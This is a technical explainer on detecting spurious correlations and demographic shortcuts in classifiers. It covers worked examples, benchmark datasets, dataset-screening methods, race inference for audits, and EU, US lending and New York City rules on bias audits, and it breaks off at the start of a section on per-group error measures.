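# Detecting Spurious Correlations and Demographic Shortcuts in Deployed Classifiers

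## What shortcuts are and why average accuracy hides them

A classifier is a program that assigns each case it receives to one of a fixed set of categories: a chest X-ray to "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", a loan application to "will repay" or "will default". Many classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing the rules by hand. They collect thousands of cases for which someone has already recorded the correct answer, the label, and adjust the network's numerical settings until its outputs match the labels. The standard procedure is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which looks for the settings θ with the lowest average loss over the n training cases:

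$$\hat\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is the input, y is the label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves further from the label. The formula weights every case equally and does not depend on how the network reaches a correct answer.

Training data usually contain features that accompany the correct answer without being evidence for it, such as the grass in photographs of cows. A spurious correlation is an association of this kind, which holds in the training data but not reliably where the classifier is used. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a spurious correlation in place of the evidence the task is about. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), the usual reference for the term, illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training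 images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout but no better than guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location. Shape or a count of white pixels would also have separated the training images, so no test on images generated the same way can show which of these rules a network has learned.

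A demographic shortcut relies on a feature that is, or stands in for, a trait such as age, sex, race or nationality. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists gender and race among the features that models exploit in this way, which leads to systematic errors on minority subgroups. Researchers study the same problem under several names. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) say that the research communities working on "shortcuts", "distributional robustness" and the "Clever Hans effect" (named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic) mostly cite their own members. AI agents can also learn shortcuts. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to associate an irrelevant marker in the prompt with web search, and then searched the web when given mathematics questions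 that required running code.

### A worked example

To look for a shortcut, an auditor picks a suspect trait or artifact, called the attribute, and divides the cases into groups. In this section, a group is all the cases with the same attribute value and the same correct label, and a group label records which group a case belongs to. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group.

In a hypothetical training set of 10,000 cases, half are labeled "yes" and half "no", and an attribute agrees with the label 95% of the time. One possible rule uses only the attribute, while another uses the real evidence, which is imperfect, and is right 90% of the time in every group.

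| Group | Cases | Attribute rule correct | Evidence rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label yes, attribute present | 4,750 | 4,750 (100%) | 4,275 (90%) |
| Label yes, attribute absent | 250 | 0 (0%) | 225 (90%) |
| Label no, attribute absent | 4,750 | 4,750 (100%) | 4,275 (90%) |
| Label no, attribute present | 250 | 0 (0%) | 225 (90%) |
| All cases | 10,000 | 9,500 (95%) | 9,000 (90%) |

The attribute rule makes 500 mistakes and the evidence rule makes 1,000, so a procedure that minimizes average error selects the attribute rule. This holds even when the learner has both cues. When they conflict, the attribute is right in 950 training cases and the evidence in 450, so the most accurate way to combine the two yes-or-no readings is to follow the attribute every time.

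On a test set with the same correlation, the attribute rule looks better than the evidence rule, with 95% accuracy against 90%. But the attribute rule's accuracy always equals the rate at which the attribute agrees with the label, so it is ahead only while agreement exceeds 90%. If the classifier is deployed where they agree only half the time, the attribute rule drops to 50% and the evidence rule stays at 90%. Worst-group accuracy on the same test set would have exposed the difference before deployment, since it is 0% for the attribute rule and 90% for the evidence rule. But calculating it requires group labels, and without them an auditor sees only a classifier with an unremarkable 5% error rate.

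### The pneumonia classifier and the hospital marker

The best-known case comes from radiology. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) assembled 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. A difference that large makes the hospital itself a strong predictor of pneumonia. The researchers measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Ranking the pooled Mount Sinai and NIH patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861.

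A network trained on images from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on the NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from Indiana, which contributed no training images. The team trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital without it.

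None of this proves that the pneumonia network used the hospital an image came from to predict disease. To test this, Zech and colleagues drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the trained network scored 0.739 on pooled images and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of NIH patients had pneumonia, it scored 0.899 on pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. This is good evidence of a shortcut, since the hospitals and the overall rate of disease stayed the same.

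Geirhos and colleagues describe the model as predicting well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too strong. The original pooled network did at least as well in Indiana as networks each trained at a single hospital, which scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so it had learned something about the disease. The pooled test mainly exaggerated how much it had learned. The Indiana figures are rough, though, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

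### Waterbirds and CelebA

Much of the research on shortcuts relies on two image datasets with known group labels, Waterbirds and CelebA. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, used both to test group DRO, a training method that targets the group with the worst performance (covered in a later section). They made Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. CelebA is an existing collection of celebrity faces. The task is to tell blond hair from non-blond, and the attribute is gender, recorded as a single male-or-not tag. The group sizes below come from *Mind the GAP* (2024).

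| Dataset | Group | Training images | Share of training | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44.0% | 9,767 |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41.1% | 7,535 |
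| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,480 |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 0.9% | 180 |

With ordinary ERM training, Sagawa and colleagues obtained 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds and 60.0% in the worst group. On CelebA the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Blond men make up so little of CelebA that a classifier could misjudge every one of them and lose less than a percentage point on average. (For Waterbirds, whose test set balances the backgrounds on purpose, the average weights each group by its share of the training data.)

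The shortcuts in Waterbirds and CelebA differ, though the two datasets are often used together. Waterbirds is close to the worked example, because a rule based on background alone gets 95% of the training images right. In CelebA, a rule that calls every woman blond and every man non-blond is right for only 55%. But 98% of the men are not blond, so a classifier can use gender as a partial shortcut by judging the hair and then lowering the blond score for men.

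### Why networks learn the easy feature

In the worked example, the model learns the shortcut because it is more accurate than the real evidence on the training data. Networks also learn shortcuts that are only as accurate as the real evidence, or less accurate. This happens because ordinary training finds simple rules before complicated ones and often doesn't go on to find the complicated ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias.

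In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strongly networks can favor simple features. They made images by stacking a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to predict the label. Performance fell to chance when they randomized the digits but did not change when they randomized the photographs, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4%. In a second experiment, on artificial data, the simple feature predicted the label correctly 95% of the time and the complex features 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature and stayed at about 95%, but reached 100% when that feature was removed.

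Training favors shortcuts because it changes the network's settings in small steps, each in a direction that reduces the loss. Learning an easy feature reduces the loss almost at once. The network then handles most cases correctly, and little loss remains to drive it toward the harder feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove a version of this for a small network. The label depends on whether two bits of the input differ, which neither bit reveals alone, while a third bit agrees with the label in most cases. The network learns the third bit first, and the stronger this shortcut grows, the more it suppresses the real relation. Accuracy tends to 100% where the third bit agrees with the label and to 0% where it disagrees, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the real relation if there were no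 shortcut. The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink toward zero as the inputs get larger. For a fixed share, the paper gives preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real relation as well, but keeps the shortcut.

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). In one test, each image held a circle and a square, and the color of each shape indicated the label to some degree. A standard image network tended to rely on the larger shape's color even when it was the less reliable indicator. That may explain why networks rely on backgrounds, which fill more of a picture than the object does. For face images, *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that ethnicity tends to be an easier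 shortcut than age when both correlate equally with the label.

Researchers differ on whether shortcut bias is unavoidable. Hermann and colleagues found little bias in linear models and more in deeper networks, and their theoretical account treats it as an inevitable result of nonlinear designs. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) describes experiments on two-part images in which changing the activation function (the simple operation each unit applies to its input) steered learning toward either part. This redirected shortcut learning but did not fully prevent it, so the two positions are closer than they sound.

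### Why counterexamples do not correct the rule

The training data in the worked example include 500 cases where the attribute predicts the wrong label. Each adds to the loss, but a large network can reduce that loss by memorizing the cases instead of correcting the rule. The ERM-trained networks of Sagawa and colleagues reached at least 99.9% training accuracy even in their worst groups, including the CelebA group where test accuracy was 41.1%.

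Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) suggest in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* that large networks tend toward whichever solution requires less memorization. In the worked example, a network that follows the attribute has to memorize 500 exceptions, while one that follows the real evidence has to memorize the 1,000 cases where that evidence misleads. Their experiments on CelebA, which weighted the groups equally, fit this idea. As they increased network width, average test error fell, but worst-group error rose from 25.6% in the narrowest network to over 60% in the wide ones.

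In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) isolate the mechanism in a simulation that they explain with cows and camels. The background matches the animal in 90% of training cases and is easier to learn than the animal. When the inputs contain nothing else, the network first learns the background, then has to learn the animal to get the exceptions right, and generalizes well. When the researchers add random noise that makes each input unique, the network instead memorizes the exceptions by their noise. Training loss reaches zero, which leaves no pressure to learn about the animal.

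There is some evidence of such storage in real networks. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching off up to three channels of a Waterbirds network shifted training accuracy by as much as 12 percentage points in the two minority groups, against about 2 in the majority groups. The network had memorized only in part, however, since it classified 48% of its training landbirds on water correctly, and 36% of the test ones.

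Preventing memorization does not by itself fix poor accuracy on rare groups. When Sagawa and colleagues, in their 2019 work, applied a penalty strong enough to stop ERM networks from fitting every training case, worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. The networks misclassified the rare group because its cases barely affect the average loss. In Bayat and colleagues' simulation, the animal feature predicted the label perfectly, so using it could remove the remaining loss, but real features are seldom that reliable. Auditors therefore need to test on held-out cases with group labels, because accuracy on minority training cases proves very little.

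### Encoding, reliance and group gaps

An audit can reveal three different facts about an attribute. The model may encode it, meaning that someone could predict the attribute from the model's internal features. The model's predictions may rely on it. There may also be a group gap, a difference between groups in accuracy or an error rate. People often take one of these as proof of another.

A network can encode an attribute without relying on it, for example when its internal features carry the attribute but its final layer gives it zero weight. The pneumonia study comes close to an example. A separate network could identify the hospital from almost every image, but when both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the pneumonia network performed about equally on pooled and Indiana images and showed no sign of exploiting the hospital. Zech and colleagues did not inspect the pneumonia network's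 features, so it probably encoded the hospital, but this was not confirmed. A network can also encode the real feature, such as the bird in front of the background, without relying on it. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) cites work in which networks trained on spurious correlations still held the real features, and retraining the final layer recovered them. LaBonte and Muthukumar caution that theory does not yet justify assuming this in general. A later section examines findings that networks encode patients' demographics in medical images, which do not show that the networks rely on demographics unless someone also tests the predictions.

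A classifier can rely on an attribute for a harmless reason and show no accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a blood marker runs higher in men than in women, and a classifier subtracts the difference before judging. Its predictions depend on sex, but it may err equally often for men and women. (It also encodes sex, since information ordinarily has to pass through the model to affect the output.) The worked example contains a more worrying case. Of its 10,000 cases, 5,000 have the attribute and 5,000 don't, and the attribute rule is right for 4,750 in each group. If the attribute were sex, an auditor would find 95% accuracy for both men and women, even though the rule uses nothing but sex. The failure appears only when the cases for each sex are also split by the correct label.

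A classifier can also perform worse on one group without relying on a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports gaps even with balanced data and no obvious shortcut, where one group's cases are harder for the model. Mislabeled cases can also produce a gap, and Sagawa and colleagues, in the 2020 work, mention that real groups may differ in how noisy their labels are. If one hospital's records contain more wrong diagnoses, a classifier that is always right will score worse there, even if it has no information about the hospital. Retraining it on those records to close the gap would teach it the hospital's mistakes.

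## Choosing attributes to test and obtaining group labels

Encoding, reliance and group gaps each concern a particular attribute, so an audit starts with a list of attributes to test. The audit will usually miss a shortcut based on an unlisted attribute unless the auditor also uses the open-ended search methods covered in a later section. The auditor then needs group labels for each attribute. These labels are often expensive or incomplete, and collecting them is sometimes illegal.

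### Drawing up the list

Most lists of attributes to test begin with protected traits, on which the law forbids discrimination. In US lending, these include race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. Auditors test these traits even without a specific reason to suspect a demographic shortcut, because of the harm one would do.

A classifier that never receives a protected trait can still use it through a proxy, an input that carries information about the trait. Surname and neighborhood can indicate race, and an obligation to pay alimony indicates marital status. When the inputs are columns in a table, the auditor can check which groups differ on each column, or train a small model to predict the trait from all of them. The second method also finds inputs that indicate the trait only in combination. Images and free text have no such columns, so the auditor has to train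 a model to predict the trait from the raw input.

The list should also include traces of how the data were collected, such as the hospital, the scanner, the year or the person who assigned the label. The best way to find these is to ask whoever assembled the dataset where the positive and negative cases came from. If they came from different places, as many of the pneumonia cases in the previous section did, anything that differs between the places is a candidate. Missing values can also be traces. For example, a missing laboratory result often means that a doctor saw no reason to order the test, so it can be related to how ill the patient was.

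Combinations of traits matter too, because a classifier can do well for women and for Black applicants but badly for Black women. Five racial categories, two sexes and two possible correct labels make 20 groups. Adding three age bands makes 60, many of them too small to measure precisely, so an auditor needs some way to rank the combinations to test.

### Screening a dataset with G-AUDIT

An attribute can serve as a shortcut only if it is related to the label and the classifier can extract it from the input. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, built a screening method called G-AUDIT on these two conditions. It examines a dataset, not a trained classifier, so a team can run it before training anything. For each recorded attribute A, the method produces a utility and a detectability. Utility measures how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty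 about the correct label Y:

$$\text{utility} = MI(A;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid A)$$

MI stands for mutual information and H for entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The researchers rescale the result so that 1 means the attribute determines the label and 0 means the two are unrelated. They also correct for the number of categories, because an attribute with many values will match the labels partly by chance. In the previous section's example, the labels are evenly split and the attribute agrees with them 95% of the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit, H(Y | A) is about 0.29 bits, and the utility is about 0.71.

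Detectability measures how well a network can recover the attribute from the input X. The researchers train a network to produce a prediction Â of the attribute, and compute the mutual information between the prediction and the truth:

$$\text{detectability} = MI(A;\hat{A})$$

They split the data into parts, train a network on all but one, predict the attribute in the part left out, and repeat until every case has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it.

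A network might guess the attribute by way of the label. If a kind of tumor is more common in old patients, recognizing the tumor helps the network guess age, even from an image with no other sign of it. When the label shapes the input, as disease shapes a scan, G-AUDIT therefore trains a separate predictor on the cases with each label. When the input leads to the label instead, splitting the cases this way can create an association that does not otherwise exist. For example, suppose that injuries and infections are unrelated but both can kill. Among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had an infection. G-AUDIT therefore keeps all the cases together when the input leads to the label.

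Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions, where the task was to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
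| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin color | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image dimensions rank above every patient trait. Both are probably proxies for the camera or the clinic. The team had resized every image to the same dimensions before the test, so the networks must have inferred the original size from other traces in the image.

These utilities look small, since 0.052 would correspond to about 63% agreement between a yes-or-no attribute and evenly split labels. To test how much such an attribute could harm a classifier, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images, varied how often it matched the label, and trained a classifier at each setting. They then tested each classifier on images where the mark always indicated the wrong label. At the utilities found in ISIC, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case by design, because the mark was always detectable and its relationship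 to the label was fully reversed in testing.

A network can partly detect skin color, so a classifier may well encode it, but skin color alone gives almost no help in predicting malignancy in these data. That doesn't rule out a large performance gap between skin-color groups, which could arise if, for example, few training images show dark skin. The result also covers only images with a value for every attribute, since the researchers dropped the rest.

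In other datasets, G-AUDIT flagged features that few people would have thought to test. Among 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. In a task of finding stigmatizing language in medical notes, the clinical specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of three kinds of language. A demographic shortcut is still possible, because specialty is itself a proxy for sex and race. All the obstetrics and gynecology patients were female, and about 95% of the pediatric patients were Black.

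Drenkow and colleagues argue that their method, G-AUDIT, would have automatically exposed shortcuts that researchers found by inspecting images, such as hospital watermarks and chest drains. This is true only if someone had recorded whether each image contained a watermark or a drain, and the hard part is thinking to record that. G-AUDIT also considers attributes one at a time, so it can miss a pair that predicts the label only in combination. And a high-scoring attribute may be legitimate evidence, as age is for skin cancer, so only someone with medical knowledge can decide whether a classifier should use it. G-AUDIT is therefore best used to decide which attributes to test first when checking what a classifier relies on.

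### What each level of access permits

Auditors have different levels of access. A journalist may have only a list of decisions, while a company's engineers have the training data.

| Access | What an auditor with group labels can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | Compare how often each group receives a yes | Which decisions were wrong |
| Scores | Compare the groups' scores, and recompute the decisions at other thresholds | Whether the scores were deserved |
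| Scores with true outcomes | Compute error rates, AUROC and worst-group accuracy | Why the groups differ |
| Internal features | Test whether the model encodes the attribute | Whether predictions rely on it |
| Training data | Count the groups, measure correlations, run G-AUDIT, retrain | What a particular trained model learned |

In the worked example, everyone with the attribute gets a yes under the attribute rule, and everyone without it gets a no. Under the evidence rule, 86% of people with the attribute and 14% of people without it get a yes, because the attribute is correlated with the correct answer in those data. An auditor who sees only decisions would find a large difference between the groups under either rule, but one who also has the true outcomes could compute worst-group accuracy and tell the rules apart.

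True outcomes can be hard to get even for the organization that runs the classifier. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a clinic biopsies only the lesions that look suspicious. Error rates computed from such records leave out the people the classifier may have wrongly rejected.

Being able to submit new cases is a separate and often more useful kind of access. An auditor who can change an input and observe the new score can test directly whether the model relies on an attribute, without seeing inside the model. A later section covers this.

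### Where group labels come from

Self-report is the usual standard for race, ethnicity and gender, since these depend partly on how people identify. The main drawback is that many people will not answer, particularly if the question comes from a bank or an employer who is about to judge them. Those who do answer may differ from those who don't. The options on the form also limit how finely an auditor can divide people later.

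Administrative records are cheaper because the labels already exist, but it is often unclear how those labels were obtained. For example, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires US mortgage lenders to ask home loan applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex. If an applicant declines, the lender notes the refusal and then records these traits, as far as possible, from the applicant's appearance or surname. The same column can therefore contain both applicants' answers and lenders' guesses. An auditor with access to the refusal notes should use them to separate the two.

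Human annotators work well when the attribute is visible in the case, such as a ruler beside a mole or a token in the corner of an X-ray. When labeling people, they can record only how someone looks, as with the male-or-not tag in CelebA. Each case costs money to annotate. Annotators also disagree, so auditors usually have two or more of them label some of the same cases to measure how often this happens.

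To save money, an auditor may label only a sample, but a random sample will contain few members of rare groups. For example, 2,000 randomly chosen CelebA training images would contain about 17 blond men. It is better to sample more heavily from cases likely to belong to the rare group and correct for the oversampling when estimating overall figures.

Another model can tag millions of cases at little cost, but the quality of its tags depends on the attribute. The detection networks that Drenkow and colleagues trained on the skin images reached F1 scores of 0.95 for the year of collection, 0.74 for sex and 0.54 for skin color. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1. A tagging model may also have learned its own shortcuts. If it recognizes women partly by long hair, the auditor's group of "women" will lack short-haired women, and the audited classifier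 may get those same women wrong.

### Inferring race from surname and address

When an organization knows people's names and addresses but not their race, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines two kinds of public census statistics: how people with a given surname divide by race, and how many people of each race live in each small area. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person is of a given race, considering both surname and place:

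$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) = \frac{P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race, surname})}{P(\text{place} \mid \text{surname})}$$

The denominator is the same for every race, so it only scales the results to add up to 1. The census does not publish where people of each race and surname live, so BISG assumes that within a race, surname and place are unrelated. This turns P(place | race, surname) into P(place | race):

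$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, place}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})$$

In a hypothetical example, 55% of people with the applicant's surname are White and 35% are Black. The applicant lives in a neighborhood of 2,000 people, including 600 White and 1,200 Black residents. The national populations below are round numbers for illustration.

| Race or ethnicity | P(race given surname) | Residents | National population | P(place given race), per million | Product | Result |
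|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.55 | 600 | 200 million | 3 | 1.65 | 13.4% |
| Black | 0.35 | 1,200 | 40 million | 30 | 10.50 | 85.0% |
| Hispanic | 0.05 | 120 | 60 million | 2 | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| Other | 0.05 | 80 | 40 million | 2 | 0.10 | 0.8% |

Each result is the product divided by the sum of the four products, 12.35. The surname alone suggested a White applicant, but adding the address made another group more likely. In another neighborhood of 2,000, with 1,800 White, 40 Black, 100 Hispanic and 60 other residents, the same surname would give a 91% chance that the applicant is White.

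A common mistake is to multiply by the neighborhood's racial makeup, P(race | place), which here is 30% White and 60% Black. That would give only a 55% chance that the applicant is Black. This calculation counts how common each race is nationally twice, because the surname statistics and the neighborhood's makeup both reflect it.

The independence assumption is only approximate. Among Asian Americans, for instance, people named Nguyen and people named Patel tend to live in different places. Assigning each person the most likely race would mislabel 15% of the people with this surname in this neighborhood, even if the probabilities were exactly right. The auditor could instead keep the four probabilities and count each person partly in every group. Either choice can distort a measured group gap, as a later section explains.

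### Sensitive data in the European Union

EU data protection law generally forbids organizations from processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age fall under the ordinary rules for personal data. Since July 27, 2026, the AI Act has contained a broad exception for finding and correcting bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added this exception as Article 4a, replacing a provision that covered only providers of high-risk systems. A provider is a company that develops an AI system or puts its name on one, and high-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending.

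Article 4a still covers these providers and extends the exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (organizations that use AI systems). For the newly included organizations, the exception applies only if the suspected bias is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

For everyone, the processing must be strictly necessary. An organization may not use sensitive data if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would do the job effectively. It must also meet these conditions, on top of the ordinary data protection rules:

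- It limits re-use of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- It controls and documents access, and lets only authorized people with confidentiality obligations see the data.
- It does not transmit the data to other parties or let them gain access in any other way.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
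- It records why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

Some audits should pass the test of necessity fairly easily, but others should not. Testing whether a classifier relies on a scanner mark doesn't require knowing patients' ethnicity, and edited or synthetic inputs may be enough to test reliance on an attribute. But measuring a classifier's error rate for real people of each ethnicity requires knowing, or at least estimating, each person's ethnicity. Two of the safeguards also make audits harder. Taken literally, the ban on access by other parties would mostly prevent an outside auditor from handling the labels, although the auditor could write the tests for authorized staff to run. And if an organization deletes its labels after a repair, it will need new ones to check whether the repair lasts.

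As of late 2026, Article 4a lets companies collect what they need for a bias audit, but the AI Act imposes no general duty to carry one out. For deployers, and for providers of systems that are not high-risk, the article expressly rules out any new obligation to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty under Article 10 to examine their data for bias and correct it. The same 2026 regulation sets that duty to begin on December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

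### Race data and disparate impact in US lending

A US lender that wants to test a credit classifier for racial bias often doesn't know its applicants' race. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit application. The most important exception is home mortgages, for which lenders must ask. These rules are part of Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Regulation B also covers collecting such data for certain small-business loans, but the CFPB cut this back in May 2026. According to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the new version excludes agricultural loans and merchant cash advances, among others, and no longer requires data on loan prices or reasons for denial.

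For other loans, a lender may ask about race to conduct a "self-test" of its compliance, provided it tells applicants why it is asking and that they need not answer. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, regulators and people suing under the ECOA generally cannot obtain the results, as long as the lender corrects any likely violation. The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as surveys of applicants or applications from fictitious people, and expressly excludes statistical analysis of existing loan files. A lender that reran its classifier on past applications, with race inferred from the names and addresses in the files, would therefore probably have no such protection for what it found, which gives it a reason not to run the test.

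Federal policy has also reduced the legal weight of what such a test might find. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be illegal discrimination if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. Regulation B had recognized this doctrine, which it called the "effects test", since 1977. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB issued a rule that removed it, effective July 21. The CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* now states that the effects test does not apply under the ECOA. Lenders still may not consider race directly, and they may not use a neutral criterion as a proxy if it was designed or applied with the intention of favoring or disfavoring a group.

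This matters for demographic shortcuts because ordinary training produces them without anyone intending it. Under the agency's current reading, a credit classifier that learned to use neighborhood as a proxy for race would not violate the ECOA unless someone intended it to use that proxy.

The rule is part of a wider change. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). The NCLC, a consumer advocacy group, objects that the CFPB is discarding 50 years of consistent authority. Before the final rule took effect, the CFPB told Congress that it no longer used disparate impact in supervising lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

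Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will accept the agency's reading of the ECOA. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws recognizing the doctrine are unchanged. It predicts the largest effects in credit cards, personal loans and car loans. Lenders generally may not ask about race for these loans, so federal protection has become weakest where group labels are hardest to obtain.

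### Missing and inferred categories in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to make hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). An independent auditor compares categories of sex, categories of race and ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio, a category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8.

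People whose sex or race is unknown do not count toward the ratios. Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules* notes that the audit must report how many people this excludes. The auditor may also leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids ratios based on very few people, but it can remove the smallest groups from the calculation every year.

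The guidance in the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) bars auditors from using imputed or inferred demographic data, which would exclude BISG. An employer with too little data of its own can use other employers' records from the same tool, or "test data". The department's only requirement for test data is that the audit explain where the data came from and why it was used.

At least one audit has used inferred labels anyway. In 2024 the firm BABL AI reviewed bias testing of a plagiarism detector made by HackerRank, a company whose software tests programmers. No self-declared labels were available, so HackerRank inferred sex and race. BABL AI disclosed this and wrote that the data would likely count as test data. That reading is hard to reconcile with the department's guidance, which offers test data as an alternative to inferred labels. But no standard for test data exists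 to rule it out, and an employer whose applicants never stated their race has few other ways to get an audit.

Even with perfect labels, these audits would reveal little about shortcuts, because the impact ratio uses only decisions or scores, not true outcomes. In the worked example, the group without the attribute would have a ratio of 0 under the attribute rule and 0.16 under the evidence rule, and both look like severe bias. Local Law 144 does not require an employer to act on a poor result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

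Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The city may therefore not have checked where the group labels in an audit on an employer's website came from.

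## Measuring errors group by group

An auditor who has the true outcomes, which New York City's impact ratios leave out, can count each type of error in each group. Counting the errors is easy, but interpreting the gaps between groups is harder, because small groups can produce large gaps by chance and a real gap can have several causes besides a shortcut.

### The basic measures

In this section, a group is all the cases with the same attribute value, unless the text says that it is also split by label. The auditor fixes the decision threshold and sorts each group's cases into true positives (TP), false positives (FP), true negatives (TN) and false negatives (FN). For a group g with n cases:

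$$\text{accuracy}_g = \frac{TP_g + TN_g}{n_g} \qquad \text{sensitivity}_g = \frac{TP_g}{TP_g + FN_g} \qquad \text{FPR}_g = \frac{FP_g}{FP_g + TN_g}$$

Sensitivity is the share of real positives that the classifier catches. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags. Accuracy mixes the two, in proportions set by the group's prevalence π, the share of its cases that are positive:

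$$\text{accuracy}_g = \pi_g \times \text{sensitivity}_g + (1-\pi_g)(1-\text{FPR}_g)$$

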